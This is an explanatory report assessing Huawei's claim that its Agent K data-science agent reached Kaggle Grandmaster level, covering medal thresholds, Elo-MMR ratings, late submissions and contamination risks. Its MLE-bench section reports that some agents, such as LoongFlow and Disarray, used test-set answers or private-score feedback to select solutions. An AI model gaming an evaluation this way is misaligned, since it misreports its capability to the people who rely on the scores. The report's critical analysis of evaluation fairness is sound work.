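# Agent K v1.0 and Huawei's claim of Kaggle Grandmaster-level data science

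## The claim, and what a Kaggle Grandmaster is

Agent K v1.0 is a data science agent, a program in which a large language model writes and runs the code for a machine learning task, from downloading the data to submitting predictions. Antoine Grosnit and colleagues at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, the Chinese company's AI research laboratory, and University College London described it on 5 November 2024 in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*. They tested it on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset and the best competitors earn the title of Grandmaster. The agent does not hold that title, but Grosnit's team wrote that it had "reached a performance level equivalent to Kaggle Grandmaster". They based this on a count of 6 gold, 3 silver and 7 bronze medals, which they calculated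 from where the agent's scores would have placed in the final rankings of competitions, most of which had already ended.

The same abstract also reports a lower result, based on a skill rating the team computed for the agent and 5,856 human competitors. The agent ranked in the top 38%, which the team called "comparable to Expert-level users". Kaggle's tiers are Novice, Contributor, Expert, Master and Grandmaster, so Expert is two steps below the level in the paper's title. The team added that the agent's rating fell within the middle half of human Grandmasters' ratings, but the Grandmaster claim is based mainly on the medals.

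Near the end of the paper, the team wrote that their claim "does not imply a formal Grandmaster title on Kaggle". They noted that some of the competitions were easier than others and that some award no medals, and said they were preparing to enter live competitions. In September 2025 they retitled the paper and made a more modest claim. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) rated an extended version of the agent slightly above the median Kaggle Master.

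### How a Kaggle competition runs

A host publishes a prediction problem, training data that include the right answers (labels), and test data without them. In Give Me Some Credit, for example, a 2011 competition, entrants received records of borrowers and had to predict which would run into serious financial trouble. Entrants train a model on the labelled records, apply it to the unlabelled ones and upload a submission file, usually a table with one row per test case, in the same format as the host's sample file. Kaggle compares the predictions with the withheld answers and returns a score on a metric the host chose in advance.

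Kaggle splits the hidden answers into two parts. While the competition is open, entrants see only their score on the first part, which sets their rank on the public leaderboard. When the competition closes, Kaggle ranks them on the second part, and this private leaderboard decides the result. Kaggle does this because people can submit many times. Someone who keeps whatever change raises the public score will end up with a model that fits the quirks of those particular cases, and the private score shows how much of the improvement carries over to other cases.

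Before the deadline, each entrant also selects a small number of submissions as final, and only the best private score among them counts. Choosing them is a skill in itself, because a competitor with fifty submissions has to guess which two or so will score well on data that nobody has been scored on yet. The submission with the best public score is often the wrong choice.

Many Kaggle competitions accept submissions after they close. Kaggle scores these on both parts of the test data without changing the official ranking, so anyone can find out years later where an entry would have finished. Agent K v1.0 got most of its ranks this way. The 6 gold, 3 silver and 7 bronze are medal equivalents, meaning ranks that would earn a medal under Kaggle's thresholds, whether or not the competition awarded medals or was still open.

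In some Kaggle competitions, entrants submit a notebook of code, which Kaggle runs, instead of a file of predictions. Agent K v1.0 could not enter these, so its record comes entirely from competitions that accept prediction files. The team listed notebook competitions as future work.

Competitions also differ in who runs them and what is at stake:

- Featured competitions are the main events. According to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, a handbook for users of the site, they can draw several thousand teams and tens or even hundreds of thousands of submissions. Companies host most of them, research organisations and universities some, and there is usually a significant cash prize. A host without a prize may offer something else, such as a job for the top competitors.
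- Research competitions pose scientific problems, and like featured ones they normally award medals.
- Playground competitions are for practice and normally award none.
- Community competitions are ones that users set up themselves, for a university course for instance. These normally award no medals either.

Packt's *The Kaggle Book* explains that a competition's page shows entrants before they start whether there are prizes and whether the result will bring points and medals.

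### What a medal takes

The number of medals depends on the number of teams. Grosnit and colleagues applied Kaggle's thresholds as follows.

| Medal | 0–99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10 + 0.2% | Top 10 + 0.2% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |

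"Top 10 + 0.2%" means ten gold medals plus one for every 500 teams, so a competition with 500 teams has 11 golds and one with 5,000 teams has 20.

Under these rules, gold medals can represent very different achievements. Winning one requires a finish in the top 10% in a competition with 80 teams, but in the top 0.4% in one with 5,000. The mix of medals also changes, from 8 golds, 8 silvers and 16 bronzes in the smaller competition to 20 golds, 230 silvers and 250 bronzes in the larger one. Someone who does well in large competitions over a long period should therefore win far more silvers than golds.

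Gold medals can be a small share of a human Grandmaster's record. The Grandmaster whose results appear on *Kaggle Achievements* has 5 gold, 38 silver and 46 bronze medals, so about one in eighteen is gold. Agent K v1.0 has 6 golds and 3 silvers among its 16 medal equivalents. One career and sixteen medal equivalents are too little evidence for a firm inference. But large featured competitions would not normally produce this mix of medals, which is a reason to consider which competitions the golds came from at least as much as how many there were.

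### The rule for the title

Kaggle has awarded its titles separately for competitions, datasets, shared code and discussion. The claim about Agent K v1.0 concerns the competitions track, where Grosnit and colleagues said a Grandmaster needs at least five gold medals.

The full rule requires five gold medals, including at least one solo gold, meaning one won without teammates, according to NVIDIA's interview with its own Kaggle competitors. The solo gold can be the hard part for people. Christof Henkel already had a good number of golds but still lacked the title, and on Dieters Blog (2022) called the solo gold the last and most difficult requirement, since most of the other entrants near the top work in small teams.

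Competitors still needed five gold medals to become Grandmasters in 2024, the year of the claim. *Nikhil Mishra's Journey to Becoming a Kaggle Grandmaster* (Basheer, 2024) reported in July that Nikhil Kumar Mishra, a data scientist at the software company H2O.ai, had just earned the title with a fifth gold. Kazuki Onodera of NVIDIA took four years to win five, according to *How This NVIDIA Kaggle Grandmaster Merges Innovation and Play* (Wang). The article put the number of Grandmasters at about 300 among 19 million users, or roughly one in 63,000. That ratio overstates the title's rarity, because many registered users never compete seriously, but it does explain why people who know the site respect the title.

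Any gold that an agent won by entering alone would meet the solo-gold requirement. But Kaggle counts only medals it has awarded, and it awards none for late submissions and normally none in playground or community competitions. Read strictly, the rule therefore does not count a medal equivalent from a finished competition towards the title. Grosnit and colleagues conceded this when they distinguished Grandmaster "level" from the title. Their remaining claim is that such medal equivalents show the same skill as five real golds.

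### Why the claim drew attention

Haitham Bou Ammar, one of the senior authors, announced the paper on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, and it became the site's number two paper of the day. He called Agent K the first end-to-end agent to reach the equivalent of Grandmaster level. "End-to-end" meant that the agent started with only a competition's web address and did everything else itself: cleaning the data, writing and training models, uploading predictions, and using the returned score to improve them.

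Earlier systems had covered parts of this. Libraries for automated machine learning could already choose and tune models, but a person had to put the data into the right format first. Language-model agents went further, but each had gaps. *AutoKaggle*, which appeared in late October 2024, little more than a week before Agent K, divided the work among five agents: a reader, a planner, a developer, a reviewer and a summarizer. Its developers tested it on eight competitions, all with tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), and let users step in along the way. In their survey of the field, Grosnit and colleagues reported that HuggingGPT did not support training models and that SEED and DS-Agent had not been shown to handle images. Agent K v1.0 worked on tables, images, text and mixtures of them. Grosnit and colleagues were surveying rivals to their own system, and they mostly recorded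 what others had demonstrated, which may be less than those systems could do.

The second novelty was the scoring. Kaggle keeps the test answers private, so researchers who want to score an agent on their own machines have to make a new test set from the labelled training data. The makers of one collection of 74 Kaggle competitions did this, as did the makers of MLE-bench, a collection of 75 that OpenAI had released in October 2024. Grosnit and colleagues objected that a high rank on such a test set might not carry over to the original leaderboard, where the human scores come from different test cases. Agent K v1.0 submitted its files to Kaggle, which scored them against the same hidden answers as the human entries. The objection seems right, and scoring through Kaggle seems the better method on this point.

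### Versions and publication

The paper has three versions, dated 5 November 2024, 4 September 2025 and 15 September 2025. The claim very probably changed in the second, since the second and third files have the same listed size, 5,999 KB, while the first is 3,359 KB. The abstract of the third version no longer contains the word "Grandmaster". It reports 9 gold, 8 silver and 12 bronze medal equivalents over 81 tasks, including 4 gold and 4 silver from prize-awarding competitions. Leaving aside the question of late submissions, four golds are one short of the five required for the title.

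The authors also changed the theory behind the agent. In 2024 they presented Agent K v1.0 as a system for structured reasoning with a memory. In 2025 Grosnit and colleagues presented the revised Agent K as an implementation of two theories of human learning, David Kolb's cycle of experience and reflection and Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners progress fastest on tasks slightly beyond their present ability. This version has nineteen authors, who credit Jun Wang and Bou Ammar with the research direction, and Grosnit and Alexandre Maraval with the design of the agent. They also released the code under an open licence. A reader had asked for it on Hugging Face after the first version came out, and Bou Ammar had replied that the team was working on it.

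No journal appears to have published the paper. Its preprint record lists no journal reference, and co-author Kun Shao's website lists it as a 2025 preprint, with the authors in a different order that begins with Bou-Ammar and Grosnit. The team does seem to have submitted it to a journal. Research Square, a platform where authors often post manuscripts while a journal reviews them, hosts a supplementary file headed *Agent K*. The file's text matches the appendix of the paper's third version and has the numbered lines that reviewers use to refer to passages. It doesn't show whether a journal accepted the paper.

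## The medals and ratings computed from past leaderboards

Agent K v1.0 could upload several prediction files to the same competition, so Grosnit and colleagues used Kaggle's rule to turn their scores into one rank. They sorted the agent's submissions by public score and kept the top k, where k is the number of final submissions the competition allowed. Then they took the best private score among those k and looked up where it would have placed on the old private leaderboard.

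Suppose a competition allows two final submissions and the agent has made three, with public scores of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 and private scores of 0.86, 0.88 and 0.89. The team keeps the two with the highest public scores, and the agent's result is the better of their private scores, 0.88. The third submission, which the team does not keep, would have scored 0.89.

This seems fair to the human entrants. Most of the competitions had closed, so Kaggle returned both scores at once, and the team could have reported the best private score. The rule is a little strict, because a human entrant can choose a file with a lower public score if they suspect it will get a better private score.

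For the few competitions that were still running or had only a public leaderboard, the team used the agent's best public score. This is weaker evidence because the agent could see the score and work to raise it, although the people on the same leaderboard could too.

### Which competitions counted

The team's list classifies 42 of its 79 competitions as playground, 16 as community and 3 as "getting started" exercises for beginners. Only the other 18 (14 featured and 4 research) are of the types that normally award medals.

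The team said they chose competitions to cover different kinds of data and to have a high average number of participants. The average is a poor guide to the size of a typical competition because one practice competition, home-data-for-ml-course, has 106,930 teams, 45% of all the teams on the list. The median competition has 1,317 teams, and eleven of the community competitions have fewer than 100.

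The published results cover the 65 of 79 tasks that the agent set up by itself and produced at least one submission for. In separate tests of the setup stage, in which the agent downloads the data and prepares them for training, it succeeded on 92.5% of the tasks, or about 73, within ten tries. So more than half of the missing 14 probably got through setup and failed later.

In the 65 competitions where it made a submission, the agent passed the 80% quantile in 22 and the 50% quantile in 40, and fell below the 20% quantile in 11. The team traced the worst results to training that did not converge, badly generated submission files and data in which some classes were much rarer than others. The 40 competitions above the 50% quantile are 62% of the 65, but only 51% of all 79 if a competition without a submission counts as a failure. The lower figure is a better guide to how the agent would do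 in a new competition, though there is a case for leaving out competitions without a submission, because people who give up before uploading anything don't appear on the leaderboard either.

### Where the golds came from

The six gold medal equivalents came from these competitions. The cut-offs follow from Kaggle's thresholds.

| Competition | Type | Teams | Gold cut-off | Share of teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
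| playground-series-s3e15 | Playground | 693 | Top 11 | 1.6% |
| playground-series-s3e9 | Playground | 765 | Top 11 | 1.4% |
| sentiment-analysis-on-movie-reviews | Playground | 860 | Top 11 | 1.3% |
| world-championship-2023-embryo-classification | Community | 111 | Top 10 | 9.0% |
| sign-language-image-classification | Community | 41 | Top 4 | 9.8% |
| sbu-ai-finalproject | Community | 37 | Top 3 | 8.1% |

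Grosnit and colleagues listed six golds, three from playground competitions and three from community competitions, but near the end of the paper they wrote that the golds came from "community, playground, and featured" competitions. The three silvers came from home-data-for-ml-course, another community competition with 44 teams, and a playground competition with 511. None of the nine golds and silvers came from a featured or research competition. When Bou Ammar announced *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* on Hugging Face, he wrote that the agent won medals "in all competition types". For the types that award medals, this could only be true of bronzes.

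Some of these medals had low thresholds. Gold among 41 teams required a top-4 finish, and sbu-ai-finalproject appears from its name to be a university course assignment. In home-data-for-ml-course, silver goes to the top 5%, so about 5,346th place would have been enough. That cut-off is uncertain because the paper lists 106,134 submissions in one place and 106,930 teams in another, which cannot both be right for the same date, and the 2025 revision lists 6,999 participants. With 6,999 teams, silver would have required about 349th place.

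An entrant whose rank was drawn at random in all 79 competitions would expect about 1.8 golds, 1.1 of them from the thirteen competitions with fewer than 250 teams. The agent won six, so it was clearly better than a random entrant. Three of its golds came from those thirteen competitions. The other three, all from playground competitions, are more impressive because a random entrant would expect only about 0.7 golds outside the thirteen.

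Playground competitions can also be harder than their name suggests. The winner of one in March 2026 used language-model agents to build a stack of 150 models, selected from 850, according to NVIDIA's developer blog. A top-11 place against several hundred teams is a good result even if some of those teams entered for practice.

### From six golds to "Grandmaster level"

A Kaggle Grandmaster needs five gold medals, all from competitions that count under Kaggle's rules. Agent K v1.0 has six gold medal equivalents, but golds from competitions that don't count would not meet this standard, however capable the agent is. Five golds are hard to get because each one usually means beating hundreds or thousands of teams, many of them competing for the prize. If class projects and practice rounds also counted, there would be many more golds to win, and five would no longer identify the same people.

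The six golds support the claim that the agent could sometimes finish near the top of a medium-sized playground competition. They are not evidence of Grandmaster level in the way the title implies, though this doesn't mean the agent was below that level.

One of the team's two replies was the caveat that they did not mean the formal Grandmaster title. This is honest, but it leaves open whether the agent had the skill that the title stands for.

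The team's other, more substantial reply was to give medals to the human entrants by the same rule, since the agent had received medals in competitions that award none. They took the 5,856 people who had entered at least three of the agent's competitions and compared each person with the agent only on the competitions they shared. If the agent won gold in 20% of these and the person in 10%, the agent was ahead by 10 percentage points.

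On this measure, the agent had a higher gold rate than 14% of the users and a lower rate than 6%. It tied with the other 80%, presumably in most cases because neither had any golds. For medals of any colour, its rate was higher than that of 42% of the users and lower than that of 23%.

The comparison removes the unfairness of counting practice medals only for the agent. But it compares the agent with everyone in the cohort, and few of them are Grandmasters. A competent competitor at any of several levels would be expected to win more medals than the typical entrant under a rule equally generous to both. A sharper test would award medals by the same rule to every Grandmaster and every Expert in the cohort, then compare each group's record with the agent's to see which is closer.

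### How Elo-MMR turns ranks into a rating

A medal count also leaves out the 49 competitions in which the agent won no medal. To include all its results, the team rated the agent and the 5,856 people with Elo-MMR. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) introduced this system for contests that rank many people at once, such as programming competitions. Elo-MMR is related to Elo, the chess rating system, which handles one opponent at a time.

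Elo-MMR first estimates a player's performance in each contest. This is the level at which the player's expected rank would equal the actual rank, given how strong the other entrants are. In the version with logistic curves, a player performing at level p finishes ahead of an opponent rated r with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(p − r)/s)),

where s is a scale for how much results vary from one contest to the next.

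In a large contest where everyone else is rated 1500 and s is 100, a player who finishes ahead of 90% of the others must have performed at the level p that gives a 90% chance of beating any one of them. Solving for p gives 1500 + 100 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1720. If the others were rated 1700, the same finish would give 1920, whereas a medal count doesn't adjust for the strength of the other players.

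The player's rating is then a kind of average of these performances that limits the influence of very unusual results. Suppose a player performs at 1720 four times, then uploads a broken file and performs at 1000. The ordinary average is 1576. With the same scale, and leaving out the starting value and the gradual fading of old results, Elo-MMR gives about 1669. If the bad performance had been 500, the ordinary average would drop by another 100 points, while the Elo-MMR rating would hardly move.

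Agent K finished at or below the middle of the leaderboard in about 25 of its 65 competitions. Grosnit and colleagues explained that its medals had not led to a higher rating because of "occasional underperformance in certain competitions". But 25 is too many to call occasional, and Elo-MMR limits how much an occasional bad result can lower a rating.

The system is less reliable for small contests. Ebtekar and Liu assume a large number of participants, so that a rank gives a precise estimate of performance, and their method treats that estimate as exact. The estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so it is about ten times as large in a contest with 41 entrants as in one with 4,100.

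### The top 38% and the Grandmasters

The agent's rating of 1542 placed it in the top 38% of the cohort and in the middle half of the cohort's Grandmasters, the two comparisons given in the abstract. Ratings between 1400 and 1500 were the most common in the cohort. The two comparisons seem at odds, since one makes the agent slightly better than average and the other makes it a typical Grandmaster.

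Both can be true because the groups overlap. If 1542 is above the Grandmasters' first quartile, at least a quarter of the Grandmasters were rated below that. More than a third of the whole cohort was rated above 1542, and nearly all of those people hold lower titles. So on these competitions, many people with lower titles were rated higher than many Grandmasters. The most likely explanation is that the rating does not measure what earned the Grandmasters their title.

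Grandmasters earned their title mainly in featured and research competitions, but most of the competitions on the team's list are playground or community ones. A Grandmaster may enter a playground competition just to try out a new library or share a simple example with beginners, and submit only one file. If they finish 900th, Elo-MMR treats that as evidence of their skill level, because it has no information about effort. Ebtekar and Liu proved that a player who wants the highest possible rating never gains by performing badly on purpose, but the people on these leaderboards weren't playing for an Elo-MMR rating, which the team calculated afterwards.

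The labels are also a problem because the team used each person's Kaggle level at the time of writing, so the Grandmaster group includes results from before its members became Grandmasters. Elo-MMR gives old results less weight as a player enters more contests, but a Grandmaster who shared only three competitions with the agent, all early in their career, would still look like a beginner.

Both effects would lower the Grandmasters' ratings and make the agent look closer to them. The size of these effects is hard to judge, since some strong competitors clearly work hard on playground competitions. The abstract also describes the rating of 1542 as Expert level, which is the safer reading.

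### The revised counts

The revised Agent K has a better record, and the 2025 version of the paper separates the medals more clearly. Grosnit and colleagues still applied Kaggle's medal thresholds to every competition, which they called standard benchmarking practice, but they counted featured and research competitions separately.

| | Agent K v1.0 | Revised Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Competitions | 65 scored, of 79 | 81 |
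| Gold, silver, bronze | 6, 3, 7 | 9, 8, 12 |
| Golds and silvers in featured or research competitions | None | 4 gold, 4 silver |
| Elo-MMR rating | 1542 | 1694 |
| Position among human entrants | Top 38% of 5,856 | Top 18% of 7,311 |

The four golds in medal-awarding competitions are the most important change. They include golds in Galaxy Zoo, an image competition; Give Me Some Credit; and StumbleUpon, which combined text with tables. These are featured competitions. Among the contests behind the eight golds and silvers, the largest had at least 5,000 participants and the highest prize was $65,000. Medals in such contests are much better evidence of skill than a gold in a class project.

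It does not cleanly measure how much the agent improved, though, because Galaxy Zoo and Give Me Some Credit were not among the original 79 competitions. StumbleUpon was, and Agent K v1.0 won neither gold nor silver there, so at least that result seems to be a gain on the same problem.

The mix of medal colours is also odd. In any competition with at least 250 teams, about half the medals are bronze. The revised Agent K won eight medal equivalents in featured and research competitions, so one would expect about four bronzes, but it won none. Eight is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the agent either beat nearly everyone or missed the medals altogether. Access to newer technology than the human entrants had could produce this pattern in an old competition.

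The revision also compares Agent K with other agents on 69 competitions, where the revised agent has 10 medals (3 gold, 4 silver and 3 bronze) instead of 29. This comparison leaves out 12 competitions, which can explain at most 12 of the 19 missing medals. Either the two counts come from different runs or different rules, or one of them is a mistake.

The new rating of 1694 put the agent slightly above the median Master, in a cohort that included 161 Grandmasters. This casts some doubt on the earlier Grandmaster comparison, when the agent's rating was 1542. The two scales are probably similar, since ratings in both cohorts were most common between 1400 and 1500. The earlier rating was therefore probably well below the median Master's, and it would be surprising if the median Grandmaster were rated lower than the median Master. This is only a rough inference because the cohorts and competitions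 differ. The new rating also has the same weakness as the old one, since Masters can enter a playground competition casually too.

The team also analyzed how difficult each competition was. They calculated Elo-MMR ratings for all Kaggle users from every medal-awarding competition in the site's history, defined a competition's level as the average rating of its medalists, and presented the agent's medals by level. They conceded that a top 5% finish is much harder in a prominent competition full of Grandmasters than in a less popular one.

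This is a better guide than the number of teams because it uses the medallists' results in other competitions, where they had a reason to try. It works less well for the small community competitions that supplied half of the original golds, because the best students in a class project may never have entered a medal-awarding competition, leaving little or no record to rate them by. It also cannot correct for effort, so a practice round in which several Grandmasters finished near the top gets a high level even if each of them spent only an afternoon on it.

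## Whether the comparison with past human entrants was fair

Even a gold medal equivalent in a hard competition only compares the agent with people who competed earlier and under different conditions. The revised Agent K could use models released after those people had finished, and the language model that writes its code may have been trained on their solutions. Agent K also entered most competitions after they had closed. Grosnit and colleagues themselves discussed the newer models and the possibility of memorised solutions. The problems with late entry follow from their description of the tests.

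### Tools the human entrants did not have

The biggest difference is pretrained networks, which have already learned general features from large collections of images or text and need only some further training for a particular task. In 2013, an entrant's model had to learn nearly all of these features from the competition's own data.

The 2024 version, *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*, concedes that the agent's access to newer tools made it hard to compare with the best competitors. As counter-evidence, it cites the agent's gold in an embryo classification contest from 2023, when similar image models were already available to everyone. That is a reasonable point, although the contest had only 111 teams. Two of the other golds came from the 2023 season of the playground series, so newer tools probably explain little there either.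 But the sentiment analysis competition dates from 2014, years before pretrained language models made such tasks much easier.

In 2025 the team measured the effect by removing every submission that relied on a model released after the competition's deadline and counting the medals again. They gave the example of MaxViT, an image network from September 2022. For tabular data, they counted medals only from competitions that ended after the release of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three widely used libraries that combine many decision trees. The agent kept 19 of its 29 medal equivalents: 7 in vision, 6 in language and 6 in tabular competitions.

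Most of the medals therefore do not depend on newer models. The four golds from medal-awarding competitions matter most, and they are more doubtful. The team did not say which of them remain under the rule, but the competition dates give some indication. Give Me Some Credit ran in 2011, about three years before XGBoost appeared, so the rule excludes that gold. Galaxy Zoo ended in 2014, and very few of the pretrained image networks now in use are that old. StumbleUpon ran in 2013 and combined text with tables, so that gold would stand only if it came from the text methods of that time. If all three are excluded, at most one of the four golds remains.

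The control is too strict in that it removes submissions without letting the agent try again with older tools. Without MaxViT, the agent would have trained some other network and might still have won the medal.

The correction is also too lenient, because it accounts for when models were released but not for when techniques became known. A language model from 2024 was trained on a decade of advice about building features and combining predictions, and can apply it to an old algorithm. Agent K v1.0 also finished its training stage with HEBO, a tool for tuning a model's settings that was published in a journal in 2022. It's hard to tell which error is larger. The team reported the corrected result as a medal count, and the rating of 1694 appears to include the submissions that used newer models.

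### Solutions the model may have read

People who do well on Kaggle often publish their code or explain their approach in the forum. Qwen-2.5, the Alibaba language model that Agent K uses, may have learned from these posts in training.

Grosnit and colleagues called the risk minimal, arguing in part that the agent adapts its solutions over many steps and combines several tools, which makes direct copying unlikely. But the agent could benefit from a winning script without copying it. Recalling which type of model won, or which column was misleading, would help a great deal.

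The team's better reply concerns competitions that ended after the model's training cut-off, which they put at the end of 2023. The agent finished ahead of more than 88% of participants in the two they named, playground-series-s4e4, which ended in May 2024, and playground-series-s5e5, which ended in June 2025. Alibaba released Qwen-2.5 in September 2024, after s4e4 ended, so the model could have trained on material from that competition if the team's cut-off date is wrong. The s5e5 result avoids this doubt because that competition ended after the model's release.

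Agent K's median quantile over 69 competitions was about 83, and it did slightly better than that where it could not have read the answers. This is good evidence that its usual level does not depend on memorised solutions.

But beating 88% of the entrants does not earn a medal in competitions of this size.

| Competition | Teams | Rank at the 88% quantile | Bronze cut-off | Gold cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
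| playground-series-s4e4 | 2,606 | About 313 | 260 | 15 |
| playground-series-s5e5 | 4,316 | About 518 | 431 | 18 |

"More than 88%" means the agent could have finished higher in one of the two contests, though presumably not in both. On this evidence, the agent is a good competitor that comes close to bronze when it has no access to old solutions. The three named golds from medal-awarding competitions were all won in contests whose solutions could have been public for a decade.

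That doesn't prove that the agent won gold by relying on memory, because two contests are a small sample and gold is hard to win among thousands of teams. The team's list contains at least six competitions that ended in 2024 or later. A better test would compare the agent's average quantile in those competitions with its average in older ones of similar type and size.

The team also tested whether an agent could do well by relying on retrieved solutions. They gave summaries of notebooks and technical reports from 24 Kaggle competitions to a ReAct-based agent, which alternates between reasoning and action, whereas Agent K follows a fixed sequence of stages that its developers wrote. Agent K did better. However, the team chose competitions that were not in the benchmark, so the experiment tests whether solutions to similar problems are enough, whereas the concern is about solutions to the same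 problem.

Agent K also did better than another ReAct-based agent that used the same Qwen model, so any solutions the model had memorised were available to both. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain Agent K's lead over that agent, but it could still have raised both agents' ranks against humans.

### Entering after the deadline

During an open competition, many teams copy good notebooks that others share, so a score good enough for silver may no longer earn bronze a week later. Agent K submitted after the competitions had closed, when rivals could no longer respond. This advantage was limited, because the final standings already included the improvements teams had made by sharing ideas. It matters mostly near the top, where rivals who saw a new entry above them might have worked harder.

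A more serious problem is that the developers saw private scores immediately, while the original entrants had to wait until the competition ended. The team did not use these scores to choose between submission files, but the scores could still influence how they improved the agent. In 2024 the team looked into the agent's worst results and suggested tools that might help. In 2025 they tested the extended agent on largely the same competitions.

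Revising an agent after seeing its results is normal engineering, and nothing suggests that Huawei's team tuned Agent K for particular leaderboards. But the rise in its rating from 1542 to 1694 comes largely from problems on which the team had already seen it fail or succeed, whereas an entrant in a new competition has no such history.

The rule for choosing submissions was also less demanding in some competitions. Most competitions on the list allow two final submissions, but Galaxy Zoo and Give Me Some Credit allowed five. The team submitted the best four files from the ReAct-based agents. If they submitted about as many from Agent K, all of them counted in those two competitions, and the agent received its best private score.

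The human entrants could also select five, usually from more attempts, though how many more varies a lot. In the six competitions behind the 2024 golds, the average team made between about 4 and 12 submissions, so many entrants did not submit very often.

Human entrants had advantages too. The agent ran for a total of two days on a tabular competition and four days on the others, while a featured competition often lasts about three months. People can also form teams and combine their members' models. The comparison would be unfair to the agent if the question were who can build the better model in a few days.

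The forum gave humans a less clear advantage. Entrants could ask questions there and learn about errors in the data while the competition was open. But Qwen-2.5 may have been trained on the same discussions, along with the winners' explanations, which usually appear only after the deadline.

### What MLE-bench controls

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* also compares agents with past Kaggle entrants, but splits the public training data to make its own test set. It therefore compares an agent's score on the new test set with human scores on the original one.

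OpenAI's list of known faults supports Grosnit and colleagues' objection to this method. In a speech recognition competition, the same speakers can appear in both the new training set and the new test set, so an agent is partly tested on voices from its training data. In a competition about requests for free pizza, one column reveals the outcome. In three others, the top score is barely better than the median, so a slightly different test set could change who gets a medal. Two of those three are also on Agent K's list, but Kaggle scores Agent K on the same cases as the humans.

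MLE-bench is better in other respects. OpenAI recommends 24 hours on standard hardware and at least three runs, because agents' results vary a lot between runs. It also supplies a plagiarism detector, which would have been useful in the Agent K tests.

| | Late submissions to Kaggle | MLE-bench | Live competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Same as for the humans | New split of the training data | Same as for the humans |
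| Agent may have newer tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent may have read solutions | Yes | Yes | Not to this problem |
| Final score available during development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Others can repeat the test | Yes, while Kaggle accepts entries | Yes | No |

Results on MLE-bench have improved quickly. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best agent at launch reached at least bronze level in 16.9% of the competitions. By February 2026, MLEvolve and PiEvolve had both reached 61.3%.

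The revised Agent K earned medal equivalents in 29 of 81 competitions (36%), and in 23% after the control for newer models. These figures aren't directly comparable with other agents' results, because the competitions differ and Agent K's include small community contests with generous medal thresholds. Even so, they make it unlikely that Agent K is still among the strongest agents of its kind.

### The dispute over test scores

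OpenAI labeled two high-scoring entries on its leaderboard, Disarray at 77.8% and LoongFlow at 62.7%, as having known leakage. It uses this label when an agent's developers say the agent used leaked test answers.

Users argued publicly about LoongFlow under *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, the entry hundredwz (2026) posted for the system's developers. AtrixTang objected that the system graded each candidate solution against the test answers and used the score to choose which candidates to develop further. The longer such an agent runs, the more it learns about the answers. AtrixTang wanted a separate leaderboard for these entries. JunnHuo pointed out that when developers keep their code private, nobody can check whether they did the same. The maintainer accepted the entry on 20 February.

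AtrixTang's objection seems right, because a person on Kaggle must choose a final submission without knowing its private score.

OpenAI separated the disputed entries on 23 March, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*. The article accused Disarray of cheating by using feedback from the private test set, and noted that Disarray had reported zero error on a GPS task. OpenAI's list of faults includes a smartphone positioning task in which leaked files make a perfect score easy to get. Still, the leakage label means Disarray's developers had disclosed what they did, so "cheating" is a harsh word.

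Machine Heart ranked Baidu's Famou 2.0 first among the remaining entries, with 64.4%, and wrote that it had used no private feedback. The article is very favourable to Baidu, and its claim about private feedback is contested. Code that the Famou team published earlier also used test scores to guide the search.

*Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), an entry from May, says that OpenAI paused new submissions in April. It reports medals in 20 of 22 competitions on the benchmark's easier subset, from a single run, and states that the agent received no signals from the test set. The developers' list differs slightly from the official one because it omits a taxi fare competition, in which they said a grading fault had denied them a medal, and includes Spaceship Titanic, which is not in the subset. On the official list they would have 19 medals out of 22, or 86%.

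Late submissions can be misused in the same way, although Grosnit and colleagues wrote that they used only public scores to decide which submissions to keep.

### Live competitions

An agent that enters a live competition has access to the same tools as the other entrants, and it cannot have read the winning solution. In 2024 the team wrote that they were preparing to join several live competitions. All 29 medals in the 2025 version are equivalents rather than medals Kaggle awarded.

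The 2025 version lists the absence of recent featured competitions as a limitation. Kaggle now hosts contests in mathematical puzzles, agent design, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning problems. Grosnit and colleagues wrote that Agent K would need substantial additions to take part in these. This reasonably explains why it stayed out of those contests, but not why it lacks official results in conventional ones. Playground competitions award no medals, but they would have been a simple place to start because the agent could already handle their format.

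Language-model agents helped win one of these competitions, in March 2026, in which entrants had to predict which customers would leave a telecom company. The winning entry was a stack of 150 models. The winner, writing for NVIDIA, described guiding the agents through a workflow based on Kaggle Grandmasters' methods. The agents explored the data, built simple models for comparison and then worked on better features.

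This is stronger evidence that agents can produce winning code than a late submission would be, because the other entrants could respond and nobody knew the private scores. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because an expert chose the workflow and directed the agents, whereas Agent K works without such guidance during a competition.

Live leaderboards have a different problem, because the other entrants now use agents too. *What Parameter Golf taught us*, OpenAI's account of an open contest it ran outside Kaggle, reports that the vast majority of submitters mentioned using agents, and that many entries were small changes to the leading ones. If the same is happening on Kaggle, an agent that wins gold there in 2026 will have beaten people working with agents. That would be a harder test than Agent K faced, but it would not measure the agent against unaided human skill. The old leaderboards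 still offer that comparison, though the agent has all the advantages of a late entrant.
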